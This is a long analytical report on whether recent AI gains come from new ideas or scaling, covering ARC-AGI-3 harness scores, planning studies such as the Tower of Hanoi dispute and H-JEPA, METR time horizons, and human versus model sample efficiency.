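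The Provider Adapter seems to meet his standard. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary and closed to rival developers, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that it uses documented features that any developer can call. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different harnesses, and with the Standard harness Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

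ARC Prize now reports both scores. It keeps the Standard harness because it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. That is a reasonable demand, but the human baseline doesn't support it very well, because people kept their memories and thoughts from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer test for comparing a model with a person.

A harness built for particular games is another matter. A team at Duke University built one that lets a model run Python programs to search its record of past actions. While building it, the team had only three public games to work with, and its harness solved all three in about as many actions as people took. ARC Prize then tried it on the full public set with Opus 4.6:

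| Game | No special harness | Duke harness |
|---|---|---|
| A variant of tr87 | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| bp35 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes tr87 as a known game and bp35 as an unfamiliar one, and *ARC-AGI-3* uses them to argue that handmade strategies don't transfer to unseen games. The example is weaker than it sounds, because neither game is among the three that the paper lists as available to the team. bp35 is also one of the hardest public games for people. Only 2 of 14 finished it, compared with 6 of 12 for tr87, so the difference in results may come partly from difficulty.

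The result does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and use the controls. The model scored zero on its own but could play one game almost as efficiently as the baseline when it had a suitable program around it.

Handmade help can also hurt performance, as Sutton would have expected. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize of ARC Prize's 2026 competition with a small open model that writes and runs its own code. According to ARC Prize, the team found that handmade tools made the model play worse. The team attributes its gains to better base models and to letting the model see the board as an image.

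### Practice on similar games

As with the grid puzzles, training on similar material could also explain part of the rise. Every company has known since March what kind of game to expect, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes training on generated lookalike games as a form of overfitting that ARC Prize wants to discount.

The best evidence on whether Opus 5 simply became better at reasoning about new games comes from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. If it had, it should have improved by a similar amount on Witness and ARC-AGI-3. Its ARC-AGI-3 score was 20 times that of Opus 4.8, but The Decoder reports that it improved far less on Witness. Its Witness score of 43.4 was statistically tied with those of Kimi K3 and Anthropic's own Fable 5.

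Ning thinks Opus 5's results on two games from Witness are consistent with training on genre-specific data. In a puzzle with common mechanics, the model stated the hidden rules before making its first move, which suggests that it recognized the type of puzzle. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning's benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used, and Anthropic has not explained the improvement.

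Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that the conventional puzzle may not test novelty and that one bad result may be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less. The two therefore disagree mainly about how general the gain is, and settling that would take detailed results on many more unfamiliar games.

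The size of a gain is also hard to compare between benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 squares a model's efficiency and gives later levels more weight, so a moderate improvement in understanding can multiply the score. If Witness's scoring is gentler, one would expect a smaller rise there even without any special training.

### Weighing the explanations

Retained memory can't explain the rise from 0.5% to 62.7%, since all of those scores come from the Standard harness. It can explain most of the remaining gap to 99.9%, but memory features are not enough by themselves. The model itself had also improved a great deal. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra nearly completed the harder ones.

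It is much harder to tell how much of this came from better reasoning and how much from practice. The replays are some evidence of better reasoning, because the newer models combined facts into working theories and used them to plan, which the earlier models had failed to do. But practice on similar games could teach the same habits. The Witness results make it fairly likely that Opus 5 had some targeted practice. There is no comparable test for Astra. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates models, gave it the same overall score as its predecessor, which hints that its gains were uneven. This is weak evidence, because the index covers very different work and the firm replaced it a day later.

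Better memory comes from the program around the model, so this report counts it as part of a new design. The improvement in the models themselves is difficult to classify because ARC Prize's analyses describe how Opus 5 and Astra played, not how their developers trained them. The gain could come from more compute, more practice games or a change in method. In January, Chollet and colleagues thought that matching human efficiency would take new ideas. Astra has now matched it by ARC-AGI-3's measure, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether that took a new idea.

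ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. Its games are small, each has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Its open competition may be more informative about methods, because entrants must publish their solutions to receive prize money. ARC Prize lists November 2 as the submission deadline and December 4 as the results date.

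## Breaking long tasks into steps

A player who has worked out the goal of a game still has to find a way to reach it. If the goal is many moves away, it helps to choose subgoals and plan how to reach them one at a time. This requires both choosing good subgoals and carrying out the steps without a mistake. People who argue about whether AI systems can plan often confuse these two abilities.

### How people choose subgoals

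Planning takes less computation with subgoals. Suppose every place on a map has three roads leading onward and the destination is ten steps away. A traveler would have 3^10 = 59,049 routes of that length to check. With a subgoal halfway, there are two sets of 3^5 = 243 routes, or 486 in total. But the traveler first has to pick the halfway point, and a bad one makes the trip longer.

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, turned this trade-off into a model. Their example is someone who leaves work to post a letter and doesn't know the way from the office to the post office. She could work out the shortest route, or she could walk to the café she visits every morning and go on from there. The model gives each leg of the trip a score and adds the scores up:

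score = −(length of the route) − (time spent planning it)

In a made-up example, a direct route takes 6 steps and 30 units of planning, so it scores −36. A route through the café takes 8 steps but only 10 units of planning, so it scores −18. The café is therefore a good subgoal even though it is a detour. The best set of subgoals has the highest average score over all the trips a person might have to make in the area.

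The right subgoals also depend on how the planner searches. A subgoal hurts a planner that moves at random, because the planner could have reached the destination without passing through the subgoal.

The team tested the model on 806 people, each of whom learned one of 30 small maps. The maps were a random sample of the 11,117 possible ways to connect eight places. Earlier studies had used a few handpicked maps, often with an obvious bottleneck such as a bridge, and on those maps most theories predict the same subgoals. Participants made 30 longer trips, mixed with short ones, and mostly saw only the roads leading from where they were. They then named the place they would choose as a subgoal for each of ten trips.

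Among the theories that explain subgoals by their purpose, the one in which people balance route length against planning effort predicted their choices best. A simple rule, that people choose places on many of the shortest routes between other places, predicted them slightly better. The rule and the theory usually favor the same places, so people may use the rule in place of the full calculation because it takes less effort.

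People's stated subgoals were weakly linked to the routes they took. When a trip had several shortest routes, the one a person had taken passed through their stated subgoal 75.3% of the time, compared with the 70.5% expected if they had picked among those routes at random. The maps also came with a list of eight possible subgoals, whereas a cook or a scientist has to think of the possibilities first.

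### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about planning in language models concerns a puzzle whose subgoals have been in textbooks for decades. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of n disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one:

1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the middle peg.
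2. Move the largest disk to the third peg.
3. Move the other n − 1 disks on top of it.

Steps 1 and 3 are smaller versions of the same puzzle, so the player divides them the same way. If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2^n − 1. Three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

In the Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude was almost always right with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight, and their scores soon fell to nearly zero. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles and essentially none with nine. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning than they had on easier puzzles, although they were well below their output limits. Putting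 the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

Some of this decline is simple arithmetic, because one wrong move spoils the whole answer. If each move is right with probability p and the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect run is p raised to the power 2^n − 1:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
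| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would fail almost two out of three ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, even if its subgoals were all correct.

But a constant error rate doesn't fit the results, so accuracy per move must have fallen as the puzzles grew. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40, which suggests an error rate of about 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve fewer than half of its five-disk puzzles, but Claude solved nearly all of them. Claude also made its first mistake after move 100 with ten disks, but before move 50 with 12.

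Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blames the test. In one replication, a model cut its list of moves short, with a note that this was to avoid making the answer too long. At ten tokens per move, though, a 64,000-token answer has room for the 12-disk solution, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before that limit. His best-founded objection concerns River Crossing, another of the four puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the models had received zeros on problems that cannot be solved.

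Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. They were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for a firm result.

Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They point out that the models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They don't accept programs as evidence, because a model can reproduce a famous algorithm without being able to follow its steps.

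The critics were right about the impossible puzzles, but output limits don't explain the main result. Both sides argued mostly about execution, though. The Tower of Hanoi is so familiar that neither a list of moves nor a program shows whether a model could find the subgoals itself. The three-pair River Crossing is a better test of planning, and the models did badly on it. The Apple team suspects that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web, which would mean the models relied heavily on solutions they had seen. These models all came out by early 2025, so their failures are weak evidence about current ones.

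### A million moves without an error

If execution is the problem, one remedy is to give the model less to do at a time. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this approach on the 20-disk puzzle and got all 1,048,575 moves right. Their model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small one that doesn't do long reasoning. A program around it repeated these steps for every move:

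1. It sent the model the overall strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the positions after it.
2. It threw away answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers were more likely to be wrong.
3. It kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.
4. It passed the winning positions on to a fresh request, which saw nothing of the earlier history.

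Suppose that each answer is right with probability p and that, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with one another. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run:

| Lead required | Each answer 99% accurate | Each answer 99.9% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | about 0 | about 0 |
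| 2 votes | about 0 | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 99% | almost 100% |

One more vote can turn near-certain failure into likely success. The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks need few extra votes per move.

The calculation assumes that the model doesn't keep making the same mistake on the same move. That was nearly true here. In two trial runs on 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong both times. In the full run, though, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

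The experiment also helps to explain Apple's results. When Meyerson and colleagues made a separate request for each move, the error rate stayed about the same as they added disks. They tested several models, including o3-mini, whose accuracy had collapsed in the Apple study. The strategy in the prompt can't fully explain the difference, since supplying it hadn't helped in Apple's tests. The collapse is more likely due to the length of the answer, because the model has to keep track of the disks through hundreds of its own earlier moves.

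But Meyerson and colleagues, not the model, decomposed the task. They wrote the strategy into every prompt and defined a step as one move. With an even number of disks, a standard strategy is to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg along and making the only legal move with another disk. A solver can follow it for a million moves without considering any subgoals. The team distinguishes "insights", meaning ideas and plans, from execution, says that it studied only execution, and calls the automatic discovery of good decompositions an open question.

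They did try having models propose ways to split a problem in two and other models vote on the proposals. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. Voting will be harder to use on open-ended plans, because the right answer has to be the most common one and the program has to recognize when two answers are the same. Giving each request more moves doesn't help, because the expected cost then rises exponentially.

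The program counts as a new design here. It used a small existing model, so the gain over earlier attempts didn't come from scaling it up.

### Learning the levels of a plan

Yann LeCun, who led the work on the 1989 digit reader, proposed in 2022 that machines should learn the levels of a plan from experience. *VJEPA* (2026) summarizes the proposal, which he called hierarchical JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). The machine would learn to predict the world at several levels and timescales, then plan with those predictions. It would predict a learned summary of each future state instead of every pixel, and would need no reward.

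LeCun's proposal was conceptual, and working versions took several years. Systems such as V-JEPA 2 (2025) could plan with learned summaries, but only at a single level. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (April 2026) said it was still unclear how to plan hierarchically with such models from visual input. Its system predicts over both long and short time spans and uses the long-range predictions as subgoals. On a real robot, it solved tasks that required temporarily moving away from the goal, which a planner that always takes the most direct step can't do.

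In October 2026, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, went further by letting each level learn its own kind of summary. LeCun is a co-author. One of their tests involves a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk through a maze to a place shown in a picture:

1. The network summarizes the current view and the goal picture at every level.
2. The top level looks for a sequence of coarse actions that brings its predicted final state as close as possible to the goal. It starts from random sequences and improves them by gradient descent, minimizing ‖predicted final state − goal state‖².
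3. The first state in this coarse plan becomes the subgoal for the level below, which plans toward it in the same way.
4. The lowest level produces actual movements. The robot carries out the first few, and the whole process starts again from the new view.

The network learns what each higher level represents by predicting its own next summary, so each level tends to drop whatever it can't predict that far ahead. In the maze, the robot's legs move much faster than its position changes. The higher levels lost most of the information about the legs but kept the position, so a high-level subgoal specifies a position but not a posture.

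| Planner in the maze | Success |
|---|---|
| One level | 18% |
| One level, but measuring distance to the goal at a higher level | 31% at best |
| Two levels | 39% |
| Three levels | 73% |
| Four levels | 63% |

The second row suggests that a better measure of distance accounts for some of the three-level planner's gain, but much less than all of it, so the division of time matters too. The planner also succeeded nearly twice as often as a version in which all levels shared one kind of summary, so using different summaries at different levels helps. These results support built-in hierarchy more strongly than those of HRM, a small puzzle-solving network whose two modules contributed very little.

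The gains didn't extend to every task. When the task was pushing a T-shaped block, adding a third level made the results much worse, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data. On videos of real robots in many different rooms, the basic method failed completely. The rooms were easier to predict than the robot arms, so the network represented the rooms but not the arms. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training the network to work out which action connects two successive states. They scored the resulting plans against recordings of expert movements and haven't yet tested them on a physical robot.

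Engineers still decide how many levels there are and how far ahead each one looks. In the four-level version that *WARP-JEPA* (2026) describes, one prediction covers 5, 10, 20 or 40 time steps, depending on the level. The woman with the letter picks the café because of where it is, not because she will reach it after a fixed number of minutes. Zhang and colleagues leave segments of variable length to future work. Their network has learned what a subgoal should describe, but the subgoal's timing is still fixed in advance. This too is a new design and not a new principle, because every level is a network trained by gradient descent.

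### How long a task an agent can finish

Language-model agents, which use tools and act over many steps, have no built-in levels of this kind, yet they can now finish some very long tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures this with the 50% time horizon, the task length at which it estimates a model succeeds half the time. Task length here means how long skilled people take to do the task. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

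METR (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The trend is more trustworthy than the estimate for any single model. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean a model can be trusted with 16 hours of work. If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour, a model with that horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so the risk probably isn't constant, but the tasks a model almost always completes are still much shorter than the ones it usually completes.

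These results are better evidence about subgoals than the Tower of Hanoi is, because METR gives the agent a goal but no list of steps. An agent that completes a day's work in software has almost certainly divided it into parts somehow. But the tasks have clear criteria for success, and a programmer's tools often show quickly that a step has failed, so an agent can recover from a poor plan.

### When nobody can say which plan is right

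Research gives much less of this feedback. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the papers' authors graded the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model that works on tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments.

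The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to those the authors had first tried, but gave them up after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches and settled on one after five. The other tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed, which one of the human authors called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their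 model budget unspent.

The agents had good reason to change their approach, because the AI reviewers they sent their drafts to pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later found. In about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. Opus 4.7 had made a similar mistake in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

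Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model. The result may still become outdated quickly, because Opus 5 scored much higher than Opus 4.8 on those games.

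These systems, then, had much less trouble carrying out a plan than choosing one and knowing when to abandon it. More training might narrow that gap, but reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good plans from bad ones. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could do this, since they recognized weak papers more readily than the agents could write strong ones. The experiment can't show whether that would work, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

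## How much data people and models need

The agents that wrote the two rejected research papers had learned from far more text than their human graders could ever read. People seem to be much more sample-efficient, meaning that they need less data to reach a given level of skill. The size of the gap depends on what counts as data and when the counting starts.

### Words heard and tokens read

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel compares how much language a person takes in with how much is used to train leading models. A person who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour, 16 hours a day, takes in about 210 million words by the age of 18 (2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18), which Patel rounds to 200 million tokens. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is between 50,000 and more than a million times as much. His summary,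 "close to a million fold", is near the top of that range.

The leading companies mostly keep the size of their training data secret, but DeepSeek published its figure. The 14.8 trillion tokens behind R1 are about 74,000 times what the 18-year-old in Patel's example has taken in.

The human figure is also a guess. BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on limited text, sets its limit at 100 million words, based on what a 13-year-old might have heard. At Patel's rate, a child would have heard 150 million by that age. Estimates for very young children imply an even lower rate, a few million words a year from adults. If Patel's rate is too high, the gap between people and models is wider than he thinks.

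### Would a larger network close the gap?

Larger networks learn more from each token. Patel counts 100 trillion synapses in the human brain and about 5 trillion parameters in a leading model, so if one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger. The Chinchilla scaling law gives an estimate of how much less data a network that much larger would need.

In that law, the loss above its floor is A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Compute is proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget a 1% larger network has to make do with about 1% less data. At the best balance, this trade no longer changes the loss, which requires

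α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The rest takes three steps:

1. The condition makes the size term β/α times as large as the data term. Together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
2. An infinitely large network has no size term. If it trains on D′ tokens, its loss above the floor is B/D′^β.
3. Setting the two losses equal gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the original, unrounded constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, an infinitely large network would need 8.5 times less data. The corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give 7.1, as do the exponents in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which fitted the law to a different text collection. The ratio depends only on the exponents, so it is the same for small and large budgets. Patel's figure of about 10 slightly overstates how much data large networks save.

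Most of the saving comes early:

| Size of the network | Data saving, original constants | Data saving, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 3.7-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 20 times larger | 4.5-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 100 times larger | 6.0-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 1,000 times larger | 7.3-fold | 6.3-fold |
| Infinitely large | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold |

A network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would therefore need about a quarter of the data, which explains little of a 50,000-fold gap.

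The calculation starts from a network with the best balance of size and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms Chinchilla's advice on this balance, but companies often train smaller networks on more data because they are cheaper to run. If a network has been trained on ten times the best amount of data for its size, the corrected constants imply that an infinitely large network could match it with about 29 times less data. Repeating text also helps, since up to about four passes over the same text work almost as well as the same amount of new text. Even together, these savings are far too small to close the gap between models and people.

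A more serious worry is that the formula adds the size and data terms as if they didn't interact. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that couples them and usually predicts larger training runs more accurately. Besiroglu and colleagues also found that the additive formula fits badly when a network has very little data for its size. They left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some of which had unexpectedly high losses. A brain with 100 trillion synapses and 200 million words has one word for every 500,000 synapses. Nobody has trained a language model at anywhere near that ratio, so the limit of 7 or 8.5 is an extrapolation.

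The limit is also on the data needed to reach a given loss, and people are worse at predicting the next token than language models were in 2022. We can't place a person on this curve. A small fall in loss might also greatly improve some skill, such as learning from a few examples.

Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". That is probably right, but it doesn't follow that the brain uses a principle unavailable to neural networks. A new design can change the curve's exponents without giving up gradient descent, as the transformer did. The calculation is good evidence that making current networks larger won't be enough, but it doesn't show whether the remedy is a new design or a new principle.

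### What people bring to a new task

A common objection is that evolution did much of the learning before birth, while a network starts from random weights. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of that learning. It has about 3 billion base pairs, of which 1–2% code for proteins. Patel gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but at two bits per base pair it is 0.75 gigabytes. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution found good settings for the learning process, including what the brain should try to predict or seek out, and that the learning itself happens during each lifetime.

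This is a good reply to the claim that evolution was a kind of pretraining. But it also means that a small amount of inherited information may greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Evolution is therefore weak support for the view that scaling is enough, because engineers would still have to find the right settings or build a system that finds them.

What people learn after birth matters too. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple platform game, then disguised its objects so that players could no longer recognize ladders or monsters by sight. The time people needed to finish rose from under two minutes to over 20. Much of their speed in the original game had come from knowing what ladders, monsters and similar objects usually do.

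A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, but has already spent 16 years seeing and moving. Patel counts all those years as training data and still finds that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 times as much. Part of the reason may be that the network has to fit in the car, and small networks need more data. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, or roughly one for every 3,000 synapses in the brain.

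However, a research team could run a much larger network in a data center. A fair comparison with a human learner would give a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in simulated worlds, videos and books, and then 30 hours to learn to drive. Nobody has yet shown an algorithm that can learn to drive under those conditions, which suggests that something besides data and memory is missing.

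Children also take in far more than words. Patel estimates that counting all the senses would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the gap to about a thousandfold. Other ways of counting remove the gap. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, which would be around 300 terabytes by the age of 12. The text used to train the largest open models takes up about 80 terabytes.

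But what people see changes little from one moment to the next, and people who are born blind are no less intelligent. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. These cases make it hard to believe that the amount people see or hear explains how efficiently they learn, though every child has some senses and can act on the world.

### Learning from a prompt

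It may be fairer to compare an educated adult with a trained model on tasks that are new to both. A language model can start using an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. The best models also solve most of ARC's grid puzzles from a few examples, and GPT-6 Astra, with its memory features, finished the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people usually need. People no longer have a clear lead on tasks like these, although practice on similar puzzles may have helped the models.

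Patel answers that trained models still need a great deal of data for each new skill. He says that AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading rules, whereas a programmer doesn't need 100 teachers to learn another language. He points to job listings for people who will turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings. During reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times.

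The listings show that companies buy this data, but not the minimum a model needs. What a model learns is used in billions of later sessions, as Patel himself notes, so paying for hundreds of experts can make sense even if ten would have produced a passable result. A controlled test would give a model and some people the same lessons in a new profession and compare their progress.

A model learns quickly from a prompt when the task is short and resembles something it knows. But this learning doesn't change the model's weights, so it is lost when the conversation ends unless notes are saved. A person who practices for months, by contrast, keeps getting better.

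Models also need a lot of data before they can learn from prompts. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that the attention heads this requires develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 12 to 25 times Patel's total for an 18-year-old. But the threshold probably depends on the text. Li and Webb's small networks developed a mechanism for abstract patterns from 100,000 very short examples, because the researchers had designed the examples to be varied.

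### Training on a child's share of text

The BabyLM competition is the most direct test of what current methods can do with as little text as a child gets. Entrants train a network on at most 100 million words in the main track, or 10 million in a smaller one. The standard training text includes speech to children, children's stories and film subtitles. Since 2025, a network may go through its text no more than ten times.

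One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A network gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. In the third round, reported in November 2025, some networks did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but they scored lower than both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding.

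The average scores on language tasks also allow a comparison between better methods and more text:

| Network | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ordinary training | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Winning entry for language tasks, 2025 | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT won the 2024 round. It is a transformer that learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words from the words on either side, with several smaller changes. Trained on 10 million words, it scored higher than GPT-2 trained on 100 million, so on this measure the changes helped more than using ten times the data. The organizers trained GPT-2 as a deliberately simple baseline, so the comparison somewhat overstates GPT-BERT's advantage. In 2025 nobody beat GPT-BERT with 100 million words, and the best score with 10 million rose by only one point.

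Extra computation didn't make up for the lack of text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules limit the number of training words and passes over them but not the FLOPs, so entrants could have used much larger networks. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between compute and scores in the two text-only tracks.

BabyLM also tests the objection that people choose what to look at and get feedback on their own mistakes, while a language model reads whatever text comes next. In 2025 a new track let a larger model comment on what the small network wrote. In the winning entry, the network completed stories and a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. The network scored 54.4 on the language tasks, well below the 63.0 that GPT-BERT reached from text alone. This doesn't refute the objection, because feedback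 from a language model is a poor substitute for a child's conversations, but the benefit of feedback is not easy to get.

The order of the training text has mattered less than many entrants hoped. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that arranging it by hand from simple to complex brings no consistent improvement. Methods that adjust what the network trains on according to its progress have a larger effect. For example, the 2025 winner among entries trained on 10 million words concentrated on hidden words that the network predicted poorly.

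Bazin and colleagues also doubt that these networks learn as children do. Children hear each sentence once, not ten times. Training on text that resembles what children hear has mixed effects on the scores, and the 2025 winner used no speech directed at children. Most of the networks Bazin and colleagues reviewed were below human level in grammar. The results are better evidence of how much engineers can get a network to learn from 100 million words than of how children learn language.

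### Human scores after two hours of play

Gradient-trained networks have come much closer to human efficiency in Atari games. The Atari 100k test covers 26 games and allows 100,000 actions in each, or about two hours of play. Researchers usually report

(network's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

so that 1 is the human level. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first network to pass 1 on both the mean (1.90) and the median (1.16). Its successor in *EfficientZero V2* (2024) raised these to 2.43 and 1.29.

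EfficientZero gets more out of each action by learning a model of the game:

1. One part of the network turns the screen into a compact description of the current state.
2. Another part predicts the next state and reward for any action.
3. Before acting, the program uses these predictions to compare possible futures. The second version considers only 32 imagined states per decision.
4. The program also goes back over old experience with its improved network and learns from it again.

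*Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) reached the human level in the same two hours without planning, by using a larger network that learned from its stored experience more often. It did about as well as DeepMind's original Atari network did after 256 hours, with about 1/128 of the data. All of these programs still train networks by gradient descent, so new designs and refinements can save far more data than the 7-fold limit for larger networks might suggest. But the original network used data very inefficiently, and nobody knows whether language models have as much room to improve.

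The averages include some very poor results. EfficientZero V2 scored about 62,000 on Asterix, where the human score is 8,500, but only about 100 on Private Eye, where the human score is nearly 70,000. It beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. People still outscored every network in the comparison on nine games, including Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo in stages. In these nine games, a player often has to explore widely or complete a long series of steps before earning many points.

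With more play, agents eventually succeed even at those games. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) passed the human benchmark on all 57 games in a larger collection after 390 million frames per game, or about 1,800 hours. An earlier agent needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play. Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge were among the last games on which each agent passed that benchmark. People have a head start in such games because they already know what keys and ladders are for, which these networks have to discover by accident.

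Most of the reduction in real play comes from doing more computation per action. This tradeoff is worthwhile where real experience is expensive, as in robotics. Language-model companies have had less reason to make it, because text was plentiful and a program can easily check mathematics or code. For work that is slow or expensive to check, a model could in principle practice by predicting the results of its actions, as EfficientZero does. Those predictions would need to be accurate, which is much harder to achieve in an office or a laboratory than in an Atari game.

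## What researchers expect, and how long a missing idea would take to find

Even if larger networks alone can't match human sample efficiency, companies might still reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) by inefficient means. Definitions of AGI vary, but it roughly means a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Researchers disagree about whether AGI needs an idea that is still missing, and how much that would delay it.

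### Who expects what

The first four statements in this table come from *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a post on John D. Cook's website that collects quotations from leading researchers. The next two are blogger Scott Alexander's summaries in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026).

| Researcher | Position |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Recent progress, judged by eye, points to 2026 or 2027 |
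| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Everything visible today suggests that AGI will happen |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI may need one or two more big innovations |
| Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI | A hundred times the scale would not transform everything |
| Yann LeCun | The first AGI may use deep learning, but not language models |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | AGI will combine deep learning with something else |
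| François Chollet, ARC Prize | Matching human efficiency takes new ideas (January 2026) |

The post doesn't date the first four views, so they may not be current. The period Amodei gave runs to the end of 2027 and has not yet ended. Sutskever's doubt is notable because he was OpenAI's chief scientist while it scaled up its GPT models.

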